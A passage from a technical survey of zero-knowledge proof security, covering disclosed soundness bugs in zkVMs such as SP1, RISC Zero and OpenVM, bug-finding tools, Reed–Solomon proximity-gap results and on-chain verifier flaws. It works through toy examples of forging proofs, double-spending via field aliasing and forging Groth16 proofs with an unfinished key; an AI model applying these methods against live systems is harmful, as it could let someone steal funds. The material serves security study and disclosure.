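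The 70% for under-constrained circuits is hard to reconcile with the test results, in which six tools together missed more than half of the isolated bugs and four fifths of those in whole projects. Some respondents may have been thinking of the simplest cases, which the tools do find, and respondents were much less confident about semantic mismatches, which the survey lists separately. Still, a team that concluded its circuit had enough constraints because one of these tools gave no warnings would be trusting the tool more than the evidence allows.

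Manual review is part of the work for 79% of the developers and 83% of the auditors surveyed. One obstacle to wider use of tools is the effort of getting started, which 57% of developers and 45% of auditors said was high. Another is that most of the tools support only Circom, so a team that writes its circuits in Halo2, as Zcash did for Orchard, has far fewer to choose from.

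## Soundness bugs in zkEVMs and zkVMs (2023–2026)

Tools that struggle with whole Circom projects are very unlikely to handle a zkVM. A production zkVM has hundreds of thousands of constraints spread over many linked tables, according to *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026). A zkEVM has a similar structure but checks Ethereum's instructions. The faulty bit shift and faulty remainder described earlier both came from a zkEVM.

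### How a zkVM checks an execution

Takahashi, Jana and Yang (2026), in *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs*, explain the main parts with a program of three instructions. It writes 3 to one memory address, writes 1 to another, and adds the two. Running it produces a trace like this:

| Clock | Program counter | Instruction | Values read | Value written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
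| 0 | 0 | Store 3 at address −4 | none | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | Store 1 at address −8 | none | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | Add the two, store at address −12 | 3 and 1 | 4 |

The constraints on this main table, the CPU table, check that each row follows from the one before. For example, the clock must go up by 1, and the program counter, which holds the address of the current instruction, must go up by 4 unless the program jumps. A separate table handles addition. It has columns a, b and c with the constraint a + b = c, and a lookup argument checks that (3, 1, 4) appears there. Another lookup checks that each instruction belongs to the compiled program.

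Without the lookup into the program, a prover could run a different program. If the link to the addition table didn't tie the result to the two inputs, it could prove that 3 + 1 = 7.

Valida, one of the zkVMs that Takahashi and colleagues tested, had real bugs of this sort. Its CPU table uses flags to mark instructions that jump if two values are equal or unequal, but no constraint tied the flags to the instructions. A prover could change a flag to alter which instruction ran next. Another missing constraint let a prover fill the CPU table with only padding rows and get a proof accepted for a program that never ran.

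### Tying the tables together

Comparing two tables entry by entry would take too long, so a common type of lookup argument reduces each list of entries to a single number. It first combines each entry (a, b, c) into v = a + rb + r²c, where r is a random challenge. Modulo 97 with r = 2, (3, 1, 4) becomes 21 and (3, 1, 7) becomes 33. It then uses a second challenge X to turn each v into 1/(X − v). Finally, it adds the fractions from one table and subtracts those from the other, so the total is zero if the lists match.

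With X = 23, the entry (3, 1, 4) gives 1/2 = 49 on both sides, so the total is 0. If the CPU table has (3, 1, 7) instead, its side gives 1/(−10) = 29, and the total is 29 − 49 = −20 ≡ 77. In a large field, lists that don't match almost never produce a total of zero. This method also works as a permutation argument, which checks that two lists hold the same entries in different orders. For a lookup, the prover also counts how often each row of the table is used.

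Padding rows must not count toward the total, so the zkVM multiplies each fraction by a flag that is 1 for real rows and 0 for padding. Wen and colleagues found a zkVM whose memory table didn't require the flag to be 0 or 1. In the field of 97 elements, 96 equals −1, so a row with a flag of 96 can cancel a false entry elsewhere, and no other table has to support that entry.

Each memory read must also return the last value written to that address, so every access carries a timestamp, and the constraints require timestamps to increase. In the same zkVM, the timestamp comparison wrapped around at the size of the field, about 2^31. For example, suppose a zkVM works modulo 97 and accepts any gap from 1 to 31. An access at time 3 would then pass as coming after one at time 95, because 3 − 95 = −92 ≡ 5 (mod 97). Valida didn't force unused memory to start at zero, so a prover could choose what a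 program found there.

Large numbers can also cause soundness bugs. Most of these systems use the RISC-V instruction set, which works with 32-bit numbers, but many zkVMs use fields too small to hold them all. They therefore split numbers into bytes, and each part needs a range check. For example, one RISC-V instruction adds a 12-bit constant to a register. The constant −1 has the same bit pattern as 4095, which is 255 + 15 · 256, so the upper part should be below 16. The zkVM OpenVM only required it to fit in a byte. Wen and colleagues show that a prover could replace 15 with 31, which changes the constant to 8191 and therefore changes the result of the addition.

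zkVMs use dedicated circuits, called precompiles, for operations such as hashing. If a hashing precompile lacks a constraint, a prover may be able to claim a false hash, and every program that calls the precompile will accept that hash.

### Recursion and the SP1 disclosures

A long execution is too large for a single proof, so the zkVM splits the trace into shards and proves each one. It then generates proofs that it has verified the earlier proofs, and repeats this until only one remains. This process, called recursion, requires writing the verifier as a circuit, and developers can forget to include the constraints for one of the verifier's checks.

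In January 2025, Succinct disclosed three flaws in versions of its zkVM, SP1, before 4.0.0. One involved `is_complete`, a flag in the recursion circuit that marks a proof as covering the whole execution. Parts of the circuit, including its first layer, didn't constrain the flag properly, so a prover could have presented a proof of part of an execution as a proof of all of it.

The second flaw was in the ordinary verifier. SP1 keeps data fixed in advance, such as the program's instructions, in certain tables. The prover sent a list of these tables' locations, and the verifier didn't check the list against its verification key, so a prover could have directed the verifier to the wrong table. The flaw didn't affect SP1's on-chain verifier because its recursive proofs can use only verifier programs from a precomputed list.

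The third was a Fiat–Shamir error in Plonky3, a library that SP1 depends on. To save work, the verifier combined many claims about polynomial values into one sum with random weights, but the hash that produced the weights omitted the claimed values. Suppose the true values are 10 and 20 and their weights are 1 and 3, so the sum is 10 + 60 = 70. A prover who knows the weights before choosing its claims can claim 13 and 19 instead, because 13 + 57 is also 70.

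Audits had covered the code behind the first two flaws. GitLab's *SP1 has missing verifier checks and fiat-shamir observations* (2025), which reproduces the advisory, lists two audits of the verifier code and one of the recursion code. Succinct found the table-list flaw while preparing version 4.0.0. It also found the recursion flaw, as did a group from Aligned, LambdaClass and 3MI Labs. Two other researchers found the hashing error. Succinct deprecated all earlier versions and froze their verifiers so nobody would use them in production.

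SP1's recursion circuit had another soundness bug after a redesign. GitHub's *SP1 V6 Recursion Circuit Row-Count Binding Gap* (2026) describes the flaw, which affected versions 6.0.0 to 6.0.2 but not version 5. The circuit used the dimensions of the trace tables both to check a commitment and to evaluate the committed polynomials, but it didn't force the two sets of dimensions to match. A prover could therefore turn a shard proof that SP1's ordinary verifier would reject into a recursive proof that would be accepted. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-40323* (2026), the flaw was found through a bug bounty programme, and the fix makes any mismatch violate a constraint.

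### RISC Zero's confused registers

Many RISC-V instructions name three registers, two to read from and one for the result. In RISC Zero versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2, a missing constraint let a prover use the value of the first source register in place of the second. The bug affected every instruction of this form, including division, and made possible the proof that 7 % 5 = 0.

Hochrainer and colleagues found this bug with Arguzz, their fault-injection tool. Arguzz merges equivalent calculations into a single program that outputs "success" if their results agree and "oops" if they don't. It then injects an error and lets it spread through the rest of the run, so the trace is inconsistent at only one point. It also switches off the prover's own safety checks, as an attacker would. If the output changes to "oops" and the verifier still accepts the proof, the constraints have failed to rule out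 the error.

Arguzz tested six zkVMs and found three soundness bugs and eight completeness bugs. One soundness bug was in RISC Zero. Another, in Nexus, let a prover change a value as the program stored it in memory, and the third, in Jolt, let a prover change a constant as the program loaded it into a register. Fault injection found all three. The completeness bugs, such as wrong memory sizes and miscounted cycles, appeared in honest runs. Arguzz found no bugs in SP1, OpenVM or Pico, although later work found some in SP1 and Pico, and auditors have found many in OpenVM.

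RISC Zero paid a $50,000 bounty and changed 43 files to fix its bug. It also used an emergency stop to disable the affected on-chain verifiers. Applications that used its official router did not need to change anything, since the router already supported version 2.1, but others had to update their own contracts. RISC Zero rated the bug critical. GitHub's database entry, *zkVM Underconstrained Vulnerability* (2025), repeats that rating in its text but lists the severity as "low", so a team that filtered security alerts by severity could have missed it.

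Version 2.1.0 fixed this bug but still contained another. OSV's *RISC Zero Underconstrained Vulnerability* (2025) reports that signed division allowed several outputs for some inputs, and that the constraints on division by zero were too loose. Division is easy to get wrong because the obvious equation, dividend = divisor × quotient + remainder, often has several solutions. For −7 divided by 2, the quotient can be −3 with remainder −1, or −4 with remainder 1, so the circuit must also constrain the remainder's sign. For division by zero, any quotient satisfies the equation, so the circuit must separately enforce the quotient of −1 that the RISC-V standard requires. RISC Zero fixed these problems in version 2.2.0.

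### What newer tools found and missed

Arguzz can produce only some of the false traces that an attacker could. After a zkVM runs a program, other software fills in the trace's helper columns, such as the flags that mark jump instructions. Arguzz interferes with the run but not with this software, so the flags always match the instructions. A dishonest prover can write any flag directly into the trace. Arguzz therefore could not have found Valida's jump bug.

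ZEBRA, a tool by Takahashi and colleagues, searches the tables directly to check whether exactly one execution satisfies the constraints for a given program and input. It starts by letting an unknown entry be anything from 0 to p − 1, then uses the constraints to narrow the range. For 3 + 1, a correct circuit leaves only 4, while the faulty one also leaves 7. When this doesn't narrow the range enough, ZEBRA splits it in two and discards any half that contains no solution.

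ZEBRA found 11 previously unknown bugs in five zkVMs, and developers had confirmed six of them when the paper appeared. All four critical bugs were in Valida and Sphinx. The only new bug it found in SP1, Pico and Ziren was one that all three share. These three systems take a program counter of zero to mean that the program ended normally. A counter that reaches the size of the field wraps around to zero, so a program that never halted can appear to have finished. Triggering the bug requires a malformed program that an ordinary compiler wouldn't produce, and the developers left the bug unfixed to avoid slowing the prover.

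ZEBRA also certified 61 of 127 instruction targets, compared with 40 for a standard solver. These certifications cover only randomly chosen inputs, so they don't prove the instructions correct for every input. A separate mode can check a range of inputs together, and the researchers used it on up to 16,384 combinations. Division and some memory writes took too long, and the researchers excluded the CPU and global memory tables because they were too large. ZEBRA checks one table at a time and assumes the others are correct, so it can't certify the links between them. Researchers have used proof assistants to check some zkVM constraints more completely, but this takes much more manual work.

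BEAK, a tool by Wen and colleagues, focuses on places where zkVM developers are likely to make mistakes. The researchers listed 60 rules that every RISC-V zkVM must enforce, based on the instruction set and the structure of the proof system, such as the rule that register x0 always contains zero. For each rule, BEAK generates programs that test it, changes the witness at the relevant step, and checks whether the constraints still hold. Before reporting a soundness bug, BEAK generates a full proof and confirms that the real verifier accepts it.

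On 37 known bugs in six zkVMs, BEAK found 25 and Arguzz found 5:

| zkVM | Known bugs | Found by BEAK |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVM | 11 | 11 |
| SP1 | 9 | 2 |
| Jolt | 7 | 7 |
| RISC Zero | 5 | 1 |
| Nexus | 3 | 3 |
| Pico | 2 | 1 |

BEAK found the 25 bugs over five runs combined, and an average run found 22. All 12 bugs it missed were soundness bugs. Five required changes to several witness values at once, but BEAK changes one value at a time. The other seven involved parts specific to one zkVM, such as SP1's recursion system. BEAK is weakest at testing these parts because it uses rules that apply to all six systems.

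The researchers also used the 37 known bugs to validate their rules, so the 25 may overstate BEAK's performance. The 14 new bugs that BEAK found are stronger evidence because the researchers didn't use them to validate the rules. Developers confirmed and fixed all 14. Three of them, in separate codebases, violated the x0 rule. In one zkVM, a system call could write to x0. Another had no constraint that kept x0 at zero, and a third stored registers in ordinary memory, so writing to address 0 changed x0. Programs use x0 whenever they need the number zero, so changing it can corrupt many later calculations. The researchers didn't build a complete attack on a deployed system, but they point out that a bug of this kind in a rollup could let someone withdraw money that isn't theirs.

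### Bugs outside the circuits

A program running on a sound zkVM can still rely too much on the prover. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, July 2026) describes a critical bug that zkSecurity's AI auditor found in `openvm-pairing`, a library that developers compile into programs for OpenVM. The library checks whether a product of pairings equals 1, a test that many programs use to verify signatures or other SNARKs.

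The direct method computes an intermediate value f and raises it to a very large power h. The product is 1 exactly when f^h = 1. This takes many instructions, so the prover can instead supply two hints, c and u. In simplified form, the program checks that

f · u = c^r

where r is the size of the group that the pairing uses. The power h is chosen so that c^r raised to it always gives 1. The same is true of u if it belongs to a smaller field inside the large one, and f^h must then be 1 as well. OpenVM's library didn't properly check that u belonged to a smaller field.

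A small version of the check works modulo 97, with r = 3 and h = 32, and restricts u to 1 or 96. If f = 8, an honest prover supplies c = 2 and u = 1, since 8 = 2³. If f = 5, the claim is false because 5^32 ≡ 35, not 1. No hint works in this case, because f · u can only be 5 or 92, and neither is a cube. Without the check on u, a forger can choose c = 1 and u = 39, and the program accepts because 5 · 39 = 195 ≡ 1 = 1³. Setting c = 1 and u to the inverse of f works for any f, so the bug let a prover forge any pairing equality.

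OpenVM fixed the bug, CVE-2026-46669, in version 1.6.0. OpenVM's proof system was sound and correctly proved that the program had run on the hints given to it, but the program's check was too weak. Developers who use a zkVM to avoid writing constraints therefore still have to think about them when their programs or libraries take hints from the prover.

A faulty verifier can also accept false proofs even when the constraints are sound. SP1 has a verifier written in Rust and another in its recursion circuit. Its proofs contain tensors, which are arrays of numbers with stated dimensions. In versions 6.0.0 to 6.8.0, the Rust verifier didn't check that the dimensions matched the data, so a proof could declare a two-by-three array but contain eight numbers. Separate stages of the verifier could then work from inconsistent inputs and approve a false computation.

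EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* reports that Succinct published an advisory on 11 October 2026, crediting Vitalis Salis, who had reported the flaw through a bug bounty. Version 6.8.1 adds the missing check. Succinct had identified only one affected deployment, its own network for buying and selling proofs, which accepts proofs from outsiders. The flaw didn't affect verification of the Groth16 and PlonK proofs that SP1 can produce as a final step.

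### One shared zkVM or many separate circuits

A shared zkVM can attract a lot of scrutiny. SP1 had already been audited when it went through a public contest in September 2025. The contest covered 42,043 lines of Rust, and Code4rena reported one high-severity and seven medium-severity findings. A zkVM also has a detailed public specification of what each instruction should do, which most hand-written circuits lack. With this specification, a tool can detect a circuit that allows only one answer when that answer is wrong, which Picus can't do. The specification also makes tools easier to reuse. For example, Wen and colleagues needed only 200 to 600 lines of code to connect BEAK to each zkVM.

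But applications that share a zkVM can all fail together. Suppose each of 100 applications has a 5% chance of a serious flaw if it uses its own circuit, and a shared zkVM has a 1% chance. On average, five applications would be exposed with separate circuits and only one with the zkVM. With the zkVM, however, there is a 1% chance that all 100 are exposed at once. Wen and colleagues report that systems based on SP1 secure more than $5.5 billion for over 35 customers.

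The scrutiny also protects less when the code changes often. RISC Zero's register bug affected releases from 2.0.0 onwards, and SP1's recursion and tensor bugs affected releases from 6.0.0. Each affected range began with a major new version, and audits of older versions could not have covered new code. A project that upgrades immediately gets the latest fixes but also code that fewer people have examined.

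For a small team with an ordinary program, a shared zkVM still looks like the safer choice, particularly if its developers can disable a broken version quickly. A short circuit that enforces one simple rule may be safer on its own, because a few specialists can read all of it. Using two zkVMs for the same program would reduce the danger of a single flaw, but by less than one might expect, because separate teams can break the same rule independently, as happened with the x0 bugs.

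## Proven and conjectured security levels (2020–2026)

Even a zkVM with no missing constraints has some chance of accepting a false proof, because its verifier makes only a limited number of random checks. Developers express this risk in bits. A system has 128-bit security if a forger needs about 2^128 attempts to get one false proof accepted. At 10^18 attempts a second, a forger would need about two weeks for 2^80 attempts, 40,000 years for 2^100, and ten trillion years for 2^128. The Fiat–Shamir transform lets a forger make these attempts in private. If the hash gives unhelpful challenges, the forger changes the proof slightly and hashes it again.

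Most zkVMs use proof systems built from hash functions, which need no trusted setup. Deployed versions of these systems aim for 128 bits of security. But they fully reach that level only if certain conjectures about Reed–Solomon codes hold, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026).

### How FRI tests a polynomial

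A Reed–Solomon code turns a polynomial into a list of its values. Modulo 97, the polynomial 3 + 5X has the values 3, 8, 13 and 18 at the points 0, 1, 2 and 3. A list is a codeword if it comes from a polynomial of degree less than k. The rate ρ is k divided by the number of points, n, so with k = 2 and n = 4 the rate is 1/2. Replacing 18 with 50 gives a list at distance 1/4 from the code, because one of its four values must change to make it a codeword again.

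A hash-based prover encodes the witness in this way and commits to the values with a Merkle tree. If the witness breaks a constraint, some list the prover must commit to will almost certainly be far from every codeword. FRI, a protocol from 2018, lets the verifier detect this without reading the whole list.

The prover first splits the polynomial into its even and odd parts, E(X²) + X · O(X²). The verifier sends a random challenge z, and the prover commits to the values of E + z · O. For example, 3 + 5X + 2X² + 4X³ has E = 3 + 2Y and O = 5 + 4Y, where Y stands for X², and z = 10 gives 53 + 42Y. Each round halves the number of coefficients and points until only a constant remains. The verifier then picks q random positions and checks that the values there are consistent from one round to the next. Each new value depends on only two old ones, so these checks are quick. If the prover's list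 is at distance δ from the code, the q queries all fail to detect this with probability about (1 − δ)^q.

The verifier can't count on a distance greater than 1 − ρ, which coding theorists call the capacity. In the four-point example, a straight line passes through any two of the values, so every list agrees with some codeword on at least half its positions. A cheating prover therefore always has some chance that the queries land only on those positions.

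### Why the assumed distance matters

The formula also requires the random combinations to stay far from the code, but an unlucky challenge can bring them closer. Take the lists f = (0, 0, 1, 5) and g = (0, 0, 1, 1) on the same four points. Both are at distance 1/2 from the code, and so is f + z · g for 93 of the 97 possible challenges z. The other four challenges, 3, 7, 92 and 96, reduce the distance to 1/4. For example, z = 3 gives (0, 0, 4, 8), whose last three values lie on a line. After any of these four challenges, each query misses with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2.

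A proximity gap theorem limits how many such challenges exist. If f + z · g is within distance δ of the code for more than a tiny fraction of challenges, then it is within δ for all of them. Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Proximity Gaps for Reed-Solomon Codes*, proved this for distances up to the Johnson bound, 1 − √ρ, and conjectured that it holds up to capacity.

The difference has a large effect on the number of queries. The following figures are for 128 bits and ignore other sources of error:

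| Largest distance assumed | Value at rate 1/2 | Queries at rate 1/2 | Queries at rate 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique-decoding radius, (1 − ρ)/2 | 0.25 | 309 | 189 |
| Johnson bound, 1 − √ρ | 0.293 | 256 | 128 |
| Capacity, 1 − ρ | 0.5 | 128 | 64 |

At rate 1/2, if δ can reach capacity, as conjectured, each query halves the forger's chance of success, so 128 queries are enough for 128-bit security. At the Johnson bound, 1 − δ is √(1/2), so it takes two queries to halve that chance. A designer who trusted the conjecture and used 128 queries would therefore have at most 64 proven bits from them. Within the unique-decoding radius, at most one codeword is nearby, which makes soundness proofs simpler, but each query then misses with probability 3/4.

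Extra queries make the proof larger, because each one needs a chain of hashes from every round's Merkle tree. In a tree with a million values, a chain has 20 hashes of 32 bytes each. The first round alone adds 80 KiB with 128 queries, 160 KiB with 256 and 193 KiB with 309, unless the prover merges overlapping chains. Lowering the rate to 1/4 reduces the number of queries but makes the prover compute and hash twice as many values. Designers can also require a proof of work, a number whose hash starts with, say, 20 zero bits. A forger has to find a new number for each attempt, which takes about a million hashes, so this adds about 20 bits of security.

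### The refutations of November 2025

According to zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps*, researchers published six papers on these conjectures within a week in November 2025, and many commentators called the results a huge blow for SNARKs.

*On the Distribution of the Distances of Random Words* (Diamond and Gruen, 2025) disproved the capacity conjecture of Ben-Sasson and colleagues. The conjecture bounded the fraction of bad challenges by a fixed power of n divided by the size of the field. For any exponent, Diamond and Gruen constructed a sequence of codes in which random lists are close to the code more often than this bound, so a random f and g have too many close combinations on average. The rates of these codes approach 0 and their distances approach 1, so the result doesn't cover a system that keeps its rate at 1/2.

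Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, disproved three statements that researchers had conjectured up to capacity:

- Correlated agreement, from the work of Ben-Sasson and colleagues. If f + z · g is close to the code for many challenges, then f and g match codewords on one large shared set of positions.
- Mutual correlated agreement, from the designers of WHIR, a newer protocol with the same purpose as FRI. For all but a few challenges, wherever f + z · g matches a nearby codeword, f and g also match codewords on those same positions.
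- List decodability, from the designers of DEEP-FRI, a variant of FRI. Only a limited number of codewords lie near any list of values.

Crites and Stewart pointed out that older results already implied the third conjecture fails. They proposed replacement conjectures and showed that proving correlated agreement with a small enough error would also settle questions about list decoding, so designers can't avoid that older problem by working with proximity gaps alone.

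None of this affected the proofs up to the Johnson bound or settled whether the conjectures hold at a fixed distance below capacity. *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) proves proximity gaps up to capacity for Reed–Solomon codes with random evaluation points. *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026) proves the same for folded codes, which group several values into one symbol. Neither result directly covers standard FRI, which uses ungrouped values and needs evaluation points that pair up as X and −X in every round.

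### Closer to capacity in 2026

Two papers in April 2026 found failures of proximity gaps over prime fields (the integers modulo a prime). The failures occur at distances within a constant times 1/log n of capacity. *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields* (Kambiré, 2026) worked out a sketch by Krachun and Kazanin, who published their own account with Haböck, *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (2026). The construction in that account uses evaluation points with the kind of structure that FRI needs, which makes it more relevant to deployed systems than the codes with vanishing rates.

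If, for example, the constant is 1, the logarithm is base 2, and n = 2^20, the failures begin 0.05 below capacity, so a designer at rate 1/2 could assume a distance of at most 0.45. Reaching 128 bits of security would then take 149 queries instead of 128, and a system that kept 128 queries would have 110 bits. Falling back to the Johnson bound would be a larger loss.

The Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Ethereum's development, had meanwhile offered the $1 million Proximity Prize for settling the conjectures. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) sets out the challenges, which are to determine how large a distance is safe for a target error such as 2^−128 at four rates from 1/2 to 1/16.

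The main positive results came within months. *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed–Solomon Codes up to Capacity* (Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that the number of nearby codewords stays polynomial at any fixed distance below capacity, over fields of large characteristic. (A field's characteristic is the prime p for which p copies of 1 add up to 0.) Soon afterwards, *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Jeronimo, 2026) proved both proximity gaps and mutual correlated agreement over prime fields. *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* (Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi, 2026) gives a simpler account and reports that AI tools helped solve both problems.

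Jeronimo's theorem allows at most n^C bad challenges, where C depends on the gap below capacity. The April failures don't contradict this, because the theorem holds the gap fixed as n grows, while the failures move closer to capacity. On the scale used above, they would come within 0.01 of capacity only when n reached 2^100, far larger than in any practical proof.

Designers can't yet use the theorem to justify 128 queries. Jeronimo doesn't claim a competitive value for C or a useful guarantee for a particular small n. If C were 10 and n were 2^20, keeping the error below 2^−128 would take a field with more than 2^328 elements. Cantina's audit report *OpenVM v1.5.0* describes settings that assume a field with at least 2^123. Alrabiah, Goyal and Guruswami (2026), in *Combinatorial limitations of list-decoding Reed-Solomon codes*, note that the exponent in Brakensiek and colleagues' bound grows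 doubly exponentially as the gap shrinks.

The same paper shows why the field's characteristic matters. For some rate-1/4 codes over binary fields, the number of nearby codewords grows faster than any polynomial just beyond the Johnson bound. At that rate the Johnson bound is distance 1/2 and capacity is 3/4. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (2026) reports that Dao, Kominers, Thaler and Zheng ruled out the usual form of error bound for proximity gaps on binary domains. A binary-field system therefore can't rely on a general guarantee beyond the Johnson bound. Over prime fields, Alrabiah and colleagues found codes of rate about 1/3 with at least n codewords at distance about 1/2 from a single list. The result refutes a conjecture that the number of nearby codewords stays constant as n grows, but is consistent with the polynomial bounds.

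### The Ethereum Foundation's targets

Ethereum's developers want to use zkEVM proofs to check the main chain itself. In July, before the refutations, the Ethereum Foundation (2025) asked zkVM teams to aim for 128 bits, accepted 100 for the first months of deployment, and expected to tighten its rules on conjectures later. In December, Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, warned that "what was advertised as 100 bits might actually be 80" and set targets for provable bits:

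| Deadline | Provable security | Largest final proof | Also required |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of February 2026 | No minimum | No limit | Integration with soundcalc |
| End of May 2026 | 100 bits | 600 KiB | Outline of why recursion is sound |
| Early December 2026 | 128 bits | 300 KiB | Formal security argument for recursion |

The last deadline was originally the end of the year, but *zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026) moved it earlier to leave time for review before the holidays. It also asked each team for a white paper explaining how its zkVM's parts fit together, because sound components can still form an unsound system.

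Ethereum's *soundcalc* calculates a proof system's security level from settings such as the field and the rate. It gives provable figures for the unique-decoding radius and the Johnson bound, and separately estimates the level against the best known attack. The same prover and verifier code can therefore have three different security levels, depending on the analysis. In February, the team added lookup arguments, because a random challenge can fail there as well as in FRI.

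Even a security level labelled as provable needs checking. Cantina's auditors found that OpenVM's settings for 100 bits of provable security did not strictly guarantee that level. The calculation relied on limits, including limits on the field size and on the number of columns of values FRI would test together. Cantina rated the problem low in severity, and OpenVM fixed it.

The Ethereum Foundation's public tracker, *Track Progress*, doesn't show which zkVMs have met the targets. On 2 November 2026, it listed LambdaVM, OpenVM and ZisK, which had each passed all 72 instruction-set tests, but it gave no security level for any of them. Integration with soundcalc was not yet an active requirement for being listed. An October 2025 table from Starknet, a rollup project, listed RISC Zero at 96 bits and SP1 and OpenVM at 100, but didn't separate proven from conjectured security.

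The Foundation is also trying to raise the proven security levels through new mathematics. In August 2026, it opened a public contest in which people use AI agents to improve the bound for one Reed–Solomon problem, and software checks each proof.

### How much the lost bits matter

The counterexamples show that certain codes have too many bad challenges or too many nearby codewords, but they don't provide a working attack. A forger would still need a false proof whose lists behave the same way in the code a real system uses. The results "slightly degrade conjectural security", according to the podcast Zero Knowledge's notes for an episode about them. Arnon and colleagues' survey includes a concrete estimate of attacks, updated in July 2026, which lets designers judge the danger more directly.

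The bugs described in earlier sections were more dangerous in practice. Anyone who found OpenVM's missing pairing check could forge any pairing equality on the first attempt, whereas forging a proof in a sound system at 80 bits would take about 2^80 attempts. A team that has to choose would probably reduce its risk more by reviewing the constraints again than by moving from 100 bits to 128. Advertised security levels don't account for such bugs, and they assume that the hash behaves like a random function.

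But the margin has to be in place before anyone relies on the proofs. Adding queries is a small software change, but it protects only future proofs. If a rollup has already paid out money on a forged proof, a stricter verifier won't recover it. If proofs kept as evidence later turn out to have 80 bits of security, the original prover can make stronger ones only if the witness still exists. Kadianakis argues that the main chain shouldn't compromise on this margin, because a forger could create tokens from nothing or rewrite the chain's records.

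According to the documentation of eth-act, the group behind the tracker's instruction tests, projects may run at about 100 bits of security while proofs are optional and little money depends on them, but should reach at least 128 before Ethereum makes proofs mandatory. This compromise lets teams find implementation bugs in real use without risking much money on an uncertain security margin. It works only if teams raise the security level before more money depends on the proofs, and users can't check that from an instruction-set score.

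## Bugs in on-chain verifier contracts (2019–2026)

Checking a proof is only part of a verifier contract's job. To withdraw money from a service like Tornado Cash, a user sends the contract a proof and some public inputs, such as the nullifier and the address that should receive the money. The contract runs the proof system's *Verify* algorithm and pays out if the proof passes. A thief can attack the steps before or after that algorithm, even if the circuit has every constraint it needs.

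The contract must check that each public input is in the range the circuit uses. It must use a fixed verification key, because a user who could supply the key could choose one for a circuit that accepts anything. It must act only on the amounts and addresses the proof covers. If the recipient's address isn't a public input, anyone who sees a pending withdrawal can copy the proof and attach their own address. The contract must also reject reused proofs, usually by keeping a list of spent nullifiers.

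Circuit analysers don't examine this code, and the practitioners whom Kolozyan and colleagues surveyed named integrations among the major gaps in security tools.

### One coin, six nullifiers

Circuits use a field of r elements, but Ethereum stores numbers in 256-bit words. For BN254, the elliptic curve that Ethereum verifiers commonly use, a word can hold about 5.29 · r values, so a nullifier x can also be written as x + r, x + 2r and so on. Reports of this bug, called field aliasing, date from 2019.

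In Groth16, the verifier multiplies each public input by its own fixed curve point. Multiplying any of these points by the group order r gives zero, so a proof that is valid for x is also valid for x + r. But the contract compares whole words when it checks whether a nullifier has been spent, so it treats x + r as new. A thief can withdraw a deposit with x, then withdraw again by submitting the same proof with x + r.

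A 9-bit word can hold 512 values, about 5.28 times the size of a 97-element field, which is almost the same ratio as on BN254. The nullifier 20 can be written as 20, 117, 214, 311, 408 or 505, so its owner can spend one coin six times. The nullifier 30 has only five forms, because the sixth would be 515, which doesn't fit in 9 bits. On BN254, about 29% of nullifiers have six forms and the rest have five.

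The fix is one line, which 0xPARC reproduces from Semaphore, a tool for proving membership of a group anonymously:

```
require(input[i] < snark_scalar_field, "verifier-gte-snark-scalar-field");
```

ZkDrops, a tool for handing out free tokens, and Nightfall, a private payment system from the accounting firm EY, both lacked such a check on their nullifiers.

Semaphore's verifier included the check, but the code that creates groups did not. A coordinator could therefore give a new group an ID larger than r, and the verifier would reject every proof from its members. This made the group useless but did not let anyone steal anything. The developers fixed this by applying the same limit to new group IDs.

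A verifier also has to check that the values in a proof are valid. Aztec, which builds private payment systems, had a C++ PlonK verifier that accepted any proof in which two particular curve points were set to 0. The code detected that 0 wasn't a point on the curve but continued, and a later step treated it as the point at infinity, which made the pairing equation hold. Quan Nguyen found the bug by testing inputs that should never work.

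### How a skipped step breaks Groth16

A Groth16 proof consists of three curve points, A, B and C. The verification key contains four more, α, β, γ and δ, and the verifier checks a single equation:

e(A, B) = e(α, β) · e(L, γ) · e(C, δ)

Here e is the pairing, and L combines the public inputs x₁, …, xₙ with fixed points K₀, …, Kₙ from the key:

L = K₀ + x₁K₁ + … + xₙKₙ

With the encoding left out, the equation becomes A · B = α · β + L · γ + C · δ. A forger can cancel the α · β term by copying A = α and B = β from the public key. They then need L · γ + C · δ to be zero, so C has to be −L · (γ/δ). Normally they can't compute this, because nobody knows the ratio γ/δ. But if γ and δ are equal, the ratio is 1, and C = −L works for any statement.

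In an example with arithmetic modulo 97, α = 5, β = 7, γ = δ = 1, and the false statement gives L = 20. The forger sets A = 5, B = 7 and C = −20 ≡ 77. The left side is 35, and the right side is 35 + 20 + 77 = 132 ≡ 35. If δ were 3, the forger would need C = 58 and would have to know that δ is 3 times γ to compute it.

zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* traces how a real key can end up with γ = δ. Groth16's setup has two phases. The first, the powers of tau, can serve many circuits. In the second, which is specific to one circuit, each participant multiplies δ by a secret random number. The snarkjs library starts the second phase with the same standard point in both places, as a placeholder. If the developer never runs the contribution command, the placeholder stays, but snarkjs still exports a verification key.

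Honestly generated proofs still verify with this unfinished key, so testing the application with real deposits and withdrawals doesn't reveal the flaw. zkSecurity's researchers deliberately skipped the step for a circuit that proves knowledge of two factors of a number. They then wrote a short script that forged a proof for 999 without using any factors, and snarkjs accepted it.

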